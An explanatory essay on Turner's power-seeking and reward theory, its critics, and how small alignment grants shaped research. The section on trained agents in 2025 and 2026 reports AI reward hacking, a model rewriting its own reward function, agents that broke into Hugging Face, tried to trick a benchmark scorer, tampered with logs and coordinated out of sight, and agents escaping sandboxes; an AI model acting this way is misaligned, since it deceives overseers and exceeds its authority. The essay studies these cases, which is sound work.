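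Turner would call a system reward-driven only if most of its skill came from searching for reward. He did not count AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, because its neural network plays extremely well even without the tree search it is normally combined with. In *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a LessWrong thread meant to settle the question, one answer reached the opposite conclusion. It pointed to AlphaZero's forerunner, AlphaGo, which picks moves by their estimated value and bases those estimates partly on simulated games that it plays to the end.

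An agent that searches through possible outcomes for the most rewarding one comes close to the optimal policies in Turner's theorems, so the theorems would matter more if developers built powerful systems this way. Turner doubted that they would, because direct search for reward had not worked at scale. A commenter on his 2024 essay disagreed and cited DreamerV3, an algorithm whose developers claimed leading results on a range of problems. Part of this dispute is about how much search a system must do to count as this kind of agent.

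Another answer in the 2024 thread is a stronger objection to Turner's argument, because it concerns the model-free methods he had limited himself to. Suppose someone uses REINFORCE to train a simple network to choose between two levers, of which only the left gives reward. Once the network always picks left, they stop training and swap the levers. The network keeps picking left forever, so it had learned a habit and was not pursuing reward. Now suppose the same method trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, and the network sees its past rewards while the levers swap from time to time. After a swap, it picks the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, although nobody has changed its parameters. In effect, it has learned to infer which lever gives reward and choose it.

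This shows that a training method which does no planning can still produce an agent that tracks reward, but not that the agent is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Pulling the lever that gives reward is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between reward and anything else. Arguments from human behaviour have a similar gap. Another answer in the thread noted that people plan ahead and still sacrifice themselves for others, but its writer expected smarter planners to pursue reward more consistently than people do.

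One commenter on Turner's essay suggested asking separately what the training algorithm optimises and what the trained policy optimises, instead of what "the agent" optimises. This removes much of the confusion. The training algorithm is designed to optimise reward, and whether the policy does too depends on the algorithm, the environment and the length of training. Ngo thought Turner had put a sound point far too strongly, and that fewer researchers were making the mistake than Turner believed.

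### Comfortable problems

A mistaken view of reward only partly explains why Turner spent so long on this work. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he also blamed his own habits. He had wanted to catch up with better-known researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and he studied analysis and topology partly because he felt he had to make up for knowing less than they did. Working from a list of textbooks also gave him a clear direction when he would otherwise have felt lost.

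Turner worried about upvotes and about someone tearing his posts apart. When a comment by a respected person confused him, he assumed he had misunderstood it. In the summer of 2019, Daniel Filan suggested that he put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem, but Turner felt unready and told himself it made more sense to keep reading papers. He kept choosing neatly bounded problems because he enjoyed proving one result after another, even when the results might be of no use.

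Turner noticed most of this in the spring of 2022, when Pope came to him with a new way of thinking about alignment. Pope started by asking why people who understand the brain's reward system don't stimulate it directly. After a few days Turner thought there was about a 5% chance that the idea led fairly directly to a solution. In the past he would have waited until he could defend every part of it, but this time he decided to risk looking silly so that more people would examine it. The work became shard theory, for which he later received funding.

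In a comment on the post, Pope said Turner's experience was common. In his view, newcomers gain status by impressing established researchers, so they learn to think in those researchers' terms and prepare defences against their objections. He thought this affects what people think as well as what they say.

Another reader replied that most of these "mistakes" are ordinary stages of a doctorate. The reader argued that students should learn what experienced people know, build credibility, and assume at first that their confusion is their own fault, since it usually is, and feared that newcomers would take the post as advice to do the opposite from the start. The reader also thought that taking only a few days to recognise a promising idea was impressive. This is a good defence of Turner's studying and deference, but it is less convincing about his choice of problems, because he had concluded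 by 2022 that he should have stopped much earlier.

Turner was also enthusiastic about a new theory when he wrote his account, and people often judge their earlier motives harshly at such times. Even if the account is accurate, it explains only why he kept proving theorems, and a problem chosen because it is comfortable can still lead to important findings.

### Is the power-seeking work still useful?

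Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, had developed relative reachability, the main rival to AUP. In reply to Turner's 2022 post, she recommended the power-seeking paper to colleagues. She agreed with him that impact measures are not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion, and said she had moved on from them too. But she thought a better understanding of power-seeking was useful, and asked why he wished he had stopped working on it sooner.

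Turner answered that the research was better than nothing, and asked Krakovna to imagine someone saying years later that people might not have solved alignment without it. He found this implausible. He added that this kind of comparison can make almost any research look unimportant, but he considered it fair in this case. Krakovna found the scenario plausible. She thought researchers might build on his formal work to design systems that have no incentive to seek power, or that seek it only within safe limits. She also thought that convincing machine learning researchers that alignment is hard would help the field coordinate on not building dangerous systems.

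No widely used design method based on the theorems seems to have appeared since, so her first reason is still a hope. Her own experience gives some support to her second reason but also shows a drawback. She later apologised to Turner for a one-sentence summary of his paper in a talk, saying that she had not meant to misrepresent it. She knew the work well and still got it wrong, which supports Turner's worry that it would mislead people who knew it less well.

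Turner and Krakovna disagreed partly because Turner was asking whether the theorems would help solve the technical problem, while Krakovna also considered whether they could persuade people. A paper can persuade people without helping to solve the technical problem, though if it does so by suggesting more than it proves, they may not stay persuaded.

### Wentworth's change of mind about subagents

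Few other reversals are well documented. Krakovna stopped working on impact measures but did not publish a retraction. In a 2023 note, Turner judged his corrigibility post the same way he judged his work on power-seeking. The clearest case involving someone else is that of John Wentworth, who rejected one of his arguments rather than a whole line of research.

Economists and AI researchers often justify treating a system as an agent with a utility function by citing coherence theorems. Roughly, these show that a system either acts as if it maximises some utility function or can be exploited, meaning it throws away resources. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth pointed out that a market of traders who each maximise their own utility cannot be exploited, but the market as a whole does not maximise a utility function. Its preferences are incomplete, so it has no preference between some pairs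 of outcomes, and where it ends up depends on where it started.

He returned to the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). By 2024 he believed that subagents might merge into one utility maximiser, and a simple example shows why. Suppose two traders can each veto a deal. In one possible deal the first trader gains 3 and the second loses 1, and in the other the reverse happens. If each deal is equally likely to come up, one of the traders will veto whichever is offered, and neither gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept either deal, each can expect to gain 1, and they act like one agent that maximises their combined gain.

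This matters for corrigibility because Elliott Thornley's proposal depends on a gap of this kind in the agent's preferences about shutdown. If agents tend to complete their preferences, the gap might not last. Thornley disputed Wentworth's reasoning, so Wentworth's change of mind does not by itself refute the proposal. Wentworth kept using subagents as a tool, so he rejected much less of his earlier work than Turner did.

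### Trained agents in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, people were asking Turner whether his essay on reward had turned out to be wrong, because language models were "reward hacking", for example by writing the expected answers to a programming test into their code instead of solving the problem. In December 2025 he replied that the term covers both gaming a specification, where an agent finds an unintended way to produce an output that earns a high reward, and optimising for reward, where it pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that calculates it. Turner thought that nearly all the known cases were of agents gaming specifications, which he had never denied would happen.

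He cited an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on gradually worse kinds of cheating and then gave it the chance to alter its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This supports his claim that pursuing the signal is rare, but it also shows that training can produce the behaviour.

He also withdrew part of the 2022 argument. He had reasoned that agents learn about their tasks before they learn about reward, so their goals form around the tasks. This might be true of a robot that starts with no knowledge, but a language model has already read about reward, and about AI systems that crave it, before reinforcement learning begins. Training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. In 2022 he had noted that he had not analysed this case. He now considered reward optimisers more likely than he had then, but still predicted that ordinary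 training would not produce one by itself. He would accept that he was wrong if a trained system, without instructions to maximise reward, chose reward over completing its task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This incident is harder to sort into his two categories. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated it with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked throughout a cybersecurity benchmark. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, were involved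 during the period investigated, and they coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

Trying to deceive a scorer resembles pursuing a reward signal more than writing test answers into code does. But an evaluation score isn't necessarily used to train the agent, and an agent might pursue a high score out of a learned habit of passing tests, or because it took a high score to be the task. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says the agents' motives, and how training produced them, still need investigation. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered another agent's actions malicious. This suggests that the agents did not all act on one fixed goal, which would fit Turner's shard theory, but one refusal could have many explanations.

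There is better evidence on whether trained agents will exceed their authority. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents by how deceptive an agent was and how far it knowingly overstepped its limits, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not allowed to use. METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Such behaviour is what the informal idea of instrumental convergence would lead people to expect, and it counts against the view that only human-like instincts could produce it. But it does little to support the theorems, which cannot predict which training methods produce such agents or how often they will overstep.

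It also does not refute Turner's 2024 essay, which excluded systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. But many of the most capable systems of 2026 are trained this way, so his reassurance now applies to fewer of the systems people worry about.

According to the introduction to their report, republished by beSpacific (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact what they wrote. They stated that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. Even unlimited access to the records might not have settled Turner's question, because the incident was not set up to make the agents choose between a higher score and a finished task.

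## Did small grants determine which questions were studied?

Alex Turner designed attainable utility preservation in the summer of 2018, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) first paid him in March 2019. The questions were older. Nate Soares was at MIRI when he and his co-authors set out the corrigibility problem in 2015, and Stuart Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he co-wrote his 2017 paper on low-impact AI. So small grants to independent researchers did not introduce these questions, but the grants could have affected who worked on them, by what methods and for how long.

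A stipend that doesn't cover computing might push researchers towards theory, which one person can do with pen and paper. A funder who backs people instead of projects might keep supporting a line of research the funder has come to doubt. Researchers who publish on a forum and rely on its readers for references might prefer neat results that are easy to defend. Nobody assigned grants at random and the group is tiny, so the best available test is to compare the same people when they sometimes had different money, mentors or employers, and different people who sometimes studied the same question on different pay.

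### Stipends and computing

Turner's doctoral grants paid for his time. Much of his work from those years is mathematics, and the experiments he ran needed little computing. Victoria Krakovna, who developed the rival impact measure at DeepMind, had a salary and access to one of the world's best-equipped AI laboratories, yet she also tested her measure in gridworlds. This suggests that a lack of money for computing was not what kept side-effect experiments small.

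The fund did sometimes pay for computing. The LTFF's managers launched the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) in December 2023, and its list *Grants* includes an earlier LTFF grant of $200,000 for computing resources to David Krueger's deep learning and alignment group at the University of Cambridge. Krueger ran a university laboratory, though, so people working alone may still have asked for less because they expected less.

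Turner's later work is a better test, because the funder stayed the same. The LTFF's 2023 grant to his team was again mostly for living costs, but the team ran experiments instead of proving theorems, adding steering vectors to GPT-2 XL, a language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. So a grant of this kind did not limit researchers to theory.

A rival explanation is that theorists proved theorems because they had few capable models to experiment on. This fits 2018 and 2019, when most of the agents available for study operated in small games. It fits 2020 and 2021 less well, because OpenAI had released GPT-2 XL in November 2019, more than two years before Turner finished his doctorate. Turner later said he had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and reinforcement learning, which probably made a text generator seem irrelevant.

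### Grants from a doubter

Oliver Habryka recommended three grants for work he thought unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, so backing a person clearly let Turner's line of research continue despite a funder's doubts. It is less clear that Turner would have dropped the subject without the money, since he had a teaching assistantship, an adviser who accepted his topic, and collaborators at Berkeley and DeepMind. The grants probably let him spend more hours a week on the same questions.

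Turner changed subject in 2022 after conversations with Quintin Pope, not because a grant had ended or a funder had objected. The LTFF then paid him much more to work on the new subject. Krakovna, whose income came from DeepMind throughout, had also moved on from impact measures by then. Two people with very different funding lost interest in the same topic within a few years of each other, so weaknesses in the topic explain the change better than their funding does.

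Other researchers also kept their subjects when their funding changed. John Wentworth continued working on natural abstraction when his grants grew, and Vanessa Kosoy continued her mathematical programme when MIRI began paying half of her stipend.

Backing people probably had one drawback. Habryka could have made the second or third grant conditional on an argument connecting Turner's theorems to the systems developers were likely to build. He did not, and Turner went years without writing one. It is hard to say whether such a condition would have helped, since Turner had already put off a similar exercise that Daniel Filan suggested.

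A finished result could also help its author win funding after he had lost faith in it. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Alexander Turner*, which explains his 2023 stipend, cites his formalisation of power-seeking and his work on steering models as examples of his insightful research. The fund published this after Turner had called his best-known post on power-seeking practically irrelevant to alignment. The fund also mentions the promising researchers he had mentored and one paper that had already come out of the grant.

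### Did forum readers reward tidy results?

Turner has admitted that he worried about upvotes and chose problems with clear boundaries, which fits the idea that the forum favoured defensible work. But in August 2019, as the commenter who named Wentworth and Hubinger told the LTFF's managers, most of the fund's grantees were not familiar names on the forum. This suggests that forum approval did not also decide who got grants.

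Habryka blamed a lack of applications from active contributors. Another participant said most alignment researchers posted little or nothing on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, so anyone who followed only LessWrong had a distorted picture of the field. He thought the people one met at private research retreats, or on visits to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, were on average better than those who posted. The commenter who had raised the question doubted there were many such people and guessed 10 to 20, not counting those who already had paid positions.

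One of the people on the commenter's list of promising posters was suspicious of funded researchers who published nothing. He wrote that he would love to do private research without having to write it up, but that a field of fewer than a hundred people makes no progress unless they share what they find. His complaint makes sense only if some grantees were not sharing their work, so at least in 2019, private networks mattered more than forum approval in choosing whom to fund. By 2021 that had partly changed, since forum posts counted for a lot in the decisions to fund Adam Shimi and Wentworth.

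The forum could still have influenced what people wrote once they had money. In an online argument about whether governments should fund alignment research, one participant observed that readers can check a mathematical proof line by line, but that this doesn't settle whether the mathematics in an alignment paper applies to reality. This was true of the power-seeking theorems, whose proofs held up even as Turner came to doubt that the theorems described trained agents.

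A doctorate also rewards theorems, though. Wentworth and Shimi wrote for the forum without a thesis committee, and they produced exploratory posts and a literature review, respectively. Turner wrote for both audiences and produced a thesis full of theorems. This suggests that the university had more to do with the theorems than the forum did. Neither explanation fits Kosoy well, because she had no thesis to write and her work was as mathematical as anyone's, so she may simply have liked proving things.

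Turner's adviser may also have been unusual. In a LessWrong discussion of what kinds of people the field needed, one participant considered a list of academics interested in AI safety and knew the work of about a dozen of them at all. The participant guessed that one or two of those would happily supervise a student on a truly exploratory project, but admitted this could be wrong. If the guess was right, most students who wanted to study power-seeking or corrigibility in 2018 would have needed luck in finding a supervisor or money from somewhere else.

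### A researcher the fund refused

Richard Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher while living in Kagoshima, Japan. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) explains why he stopped. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, paid him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without work. When that money ended, he applied to the LTFF and to a fund run by the EA Foundation, and both turned him down.

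He thought Christiano had stopped funding him because his results were not obviously good enough, and that the fund managers had refused him because he had not built strong enough relationships with people who could convince them of his potential. He lived in Kagoshima, far from any centre of alignment research, and for family reasons he did not want to move. AI Safety Camp accepted him for its 2020 session in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find money for living expenses from March to May.

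Möhn lists funding, results and relationships, time, travel and knowledge as the things an independent researcher needs. He does not list computing power, although he was running machine learning experiments. He most regretted his lack of knowledge. His formal education had ended with a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014, and he thought he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning instead of trying to produce results and get hired.

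His early work was close to the subject of corrigibility. As a research student in 2016 and 2017, he experimented with interrupting reinforcement learners and wrote up questions about when an interruption changes what they learn. He then started implementing a planning algorithm, hoping the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative would hire him. After that he applied to Ought, a research nonprofit, which did not hire him, but he improved some of its software anyway. With funding from Christiano, he worked on programs based on Christiano's own proposals for building a capable system out of many small, supervised steps.

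Of the people whose accounts are public, Möhn is the one whose search for an income most clearly influenced his research. But he changed subjects mainly while looking for a job, before he had any grant. He later wrote that he should have stayed in one area, and that programming language theory, which already interested him, might have been a better choice than the field that looked most relevant to alignment. A small, dependable stipend might have let him stay in one area. It might also have paid for several more years of work that did not suit him, since he found that research left him doubting whether he was doing anything useful, whereas he could tell when software worked.

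Möhn went back to software but did not leave the field for good. He coordinated applications for a later AI Safety Camp, and in his profile next to the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* he directs readers to the Ashgro-sponsored projects in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Nobody seems to have traced what happened to the LTFF's other rejected applicants, so we can't tell which questions went unstudied because the fund rejected an application.

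### Four grants among 820

At least four LTFF grants had a stated purpose that named power-seeking, side effects or corrigibility. Three were Turner's doctoral grants, and the fourth, in January 2023, paid another researcher to develop an agenda on corrigibility. Each was for $30,000, a total of $120,000. In its announcement of the LTFF's successor, EA Funds says that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. These four were about 0.5 per cent of the LTFF's grants and about 0.3 per cent of the money.

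This count is based on the purpose the fund published for each grant, so it leaves out related projects whose stated purpose does not name one of the three subjects, such as Kosoy's general theory and David Reber's conservative agent. It is a minimum, because a search of every LTFF entry in EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which has 1,591 entries across all of the organisation's funds between 2017 and 2025, might turn up more. Any search would miss some grants. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) announced in *July 2021* that public reports had become optional for grantees, and in the sixteen months from January 2022, 52 recipients who received $1.41 million in total asked the fund not to publish one.

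Even if the true number were ten times higher, these subjects would account for about 5% of the fund's grants. Their share was somewhat larger while Turner was a student. His first grant was 3.4% of what the fund paid out in that round, and his second was about 2% of the $1.4 million the Long-Term Future Fund spent in 2020. The managers had plenty of money left to steer people towards power-seeking or impact measures if they had wanted to.

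A small grant can matter a great deal to a subject that few people study. Without Turner, the fund might have had no grantee working on power-seeking in those years. But that means his being in the field was what mattered, and he was already working in it when he applied.

### The fund's money after 2021

The LTFF grew quickly after Turner's doctoral grants. In 2021, it received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and switched from fixed rounds to accepting applications at any time. Between January 2022 and April 2023, as Bergal and colleagues report, it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, more than a third of all the money it ever gave away. It approved 37% of all applications and half of those that passed an initial screening.

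Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. The fund's managers had earlier justified small grants partly by saying that large grantmakers did little at that scale, but the largest of those grantmakers was now funding small grants indirectly through the LTFF. The fund wanted to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which agreed in 2023, as a transitional step, to give two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

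By then money was tight across the field. The managers raised their funding bar at the end of 2022, and estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. At the start of July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, about what it had been spending each month that spring. It put the weakest 40% of the applications that cleared the new bar on hold, without telling all the applicants. One person who had applied in April and emailed twice heard nothing until they complained in public, and the fund apologised.

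The higher bar did not obviously reduce funding for independent theory. The corrigibility grant, Kosoy's second $100,000 and Turner's stipend for shard theory all came later. The managers had never gathered much evidence about what their grants led to. When a donor asked in 2023 how many recipients of grants for learning new skills were doing useful work several years later, a fund representative said they had only recently begun making such grants in large numbers and had little long-term data.

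The fund's remit covered the long-term future in general, but in its last years it paid mostly for work on risks from AI. *Funding*, a directory of organisations that pay for AI safety work, still listed the fund as open to applications in spring 2026. By mid-August its managers had announced that it was closing. *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, the notice on its old EA Funds page, directs people to a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund.

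In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead says the fund is closing partly because other funders now run large programmes in the same area, the managers had other work they considered more valuable, and full-time grantmaking leaves little time to learn how research and organisations really work. There was also a legal reason. Some of the grants the lead was most excited about, including grants to individuals, created the most risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Over time, the lead wrote, "I found myself shaping what I was willing to consider" around what the charity could handle.

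This is the most direct admission by anyone at the fund that its circumstances affected what it supported. It concerns the type of recipient, not the subject of the research, and most of the LTFF's grants were well within the charity's rules. But independent researchers are individuals, so the difficulty would have affected them more than researchers at universities or nonprofits.

### Who pays for independent theory now?

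The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers decided to give roughly $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund and spend the other $2.8 million on existing applications and on projects in the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka had just started. The round is expected to distribute $15–25 million. Its contributors include Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

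On Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. A theorist working alone could therefore get money if one evaluator ranked the work highly and one funder trusted that evaluator. Turner got his funding in much the same way. Habryka and the LTFF's outgoing lead will both take part in the first round. A commenter on the announcement expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of those choosing them, and thought this was both inevitable and acceptable if everyone acknowledged it.

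The Transformative AI Fund also accepts applications from individuals, and its grants will usually be below $150,000. Its managers want to stay open to projects they would not have thought of asking for, which should help people with unfashionable ideas. But they argue that the field has plenty of ways to train people and too few organisations, and they want their early grants to produce more organisations. A researcher who needs two years to think about corrigibility does not fit that aim well. Their stated priorities are technical AI safety and governance, and they do not single out theory.

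Researchers can also apply to Manifund, where individuals direct money to projects they choose, and to Schmidt Sciences, which has offered grants of up to $5 million for technical research on understanding and controlling frontier systems. In the LessWrong discussion about the kinds of people the field needed, one of Manifund's individual grantmakers doubted that long stipends with no questions asked were a good idea for young researchers without mentors, useful feedback or, where necessary, access to frontier models. Another participant, not speaking for MIRI, believed that the institute, which had been the obvious place for much of this theory, now saw almost no existing research as promising. Independent theorists can still apply for money in 2026, but the latest well-documented grants to them date from 2023, and it is unclear who, if anyone, funds such work now.

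EA Funds cites an estimate that fortunes made in AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Wentworth has argued that a sudden $100 billion a year in government money would be bad for alignment research, because it would attract a crowd of people whose projects were about alignment in name only. The field has nothing like a clinical trial to show what works, so he expected the newcomers to soon set its standards and anyone doing useful work to have to disguise it to get funded. He said he would prefer no funding at all to public funding.

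One of Wentworth's opponents replied that private funders of AI safety also judge mostly by superficial signs. The opponent pointed out that Wentworth's own research resembles academic mathematics more than medicine, and that France, which has unusually many secure, publicly funded posts for mathematicians, has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, only two fewer than the United States. The French example is better evidence for secure jobs than for government funding. Hardly any of the independent researchers had a secure job, and most LTFF grants lasted a year or less.

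The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports on what it pays for and why, and expects to publish the first before the end of 2026.
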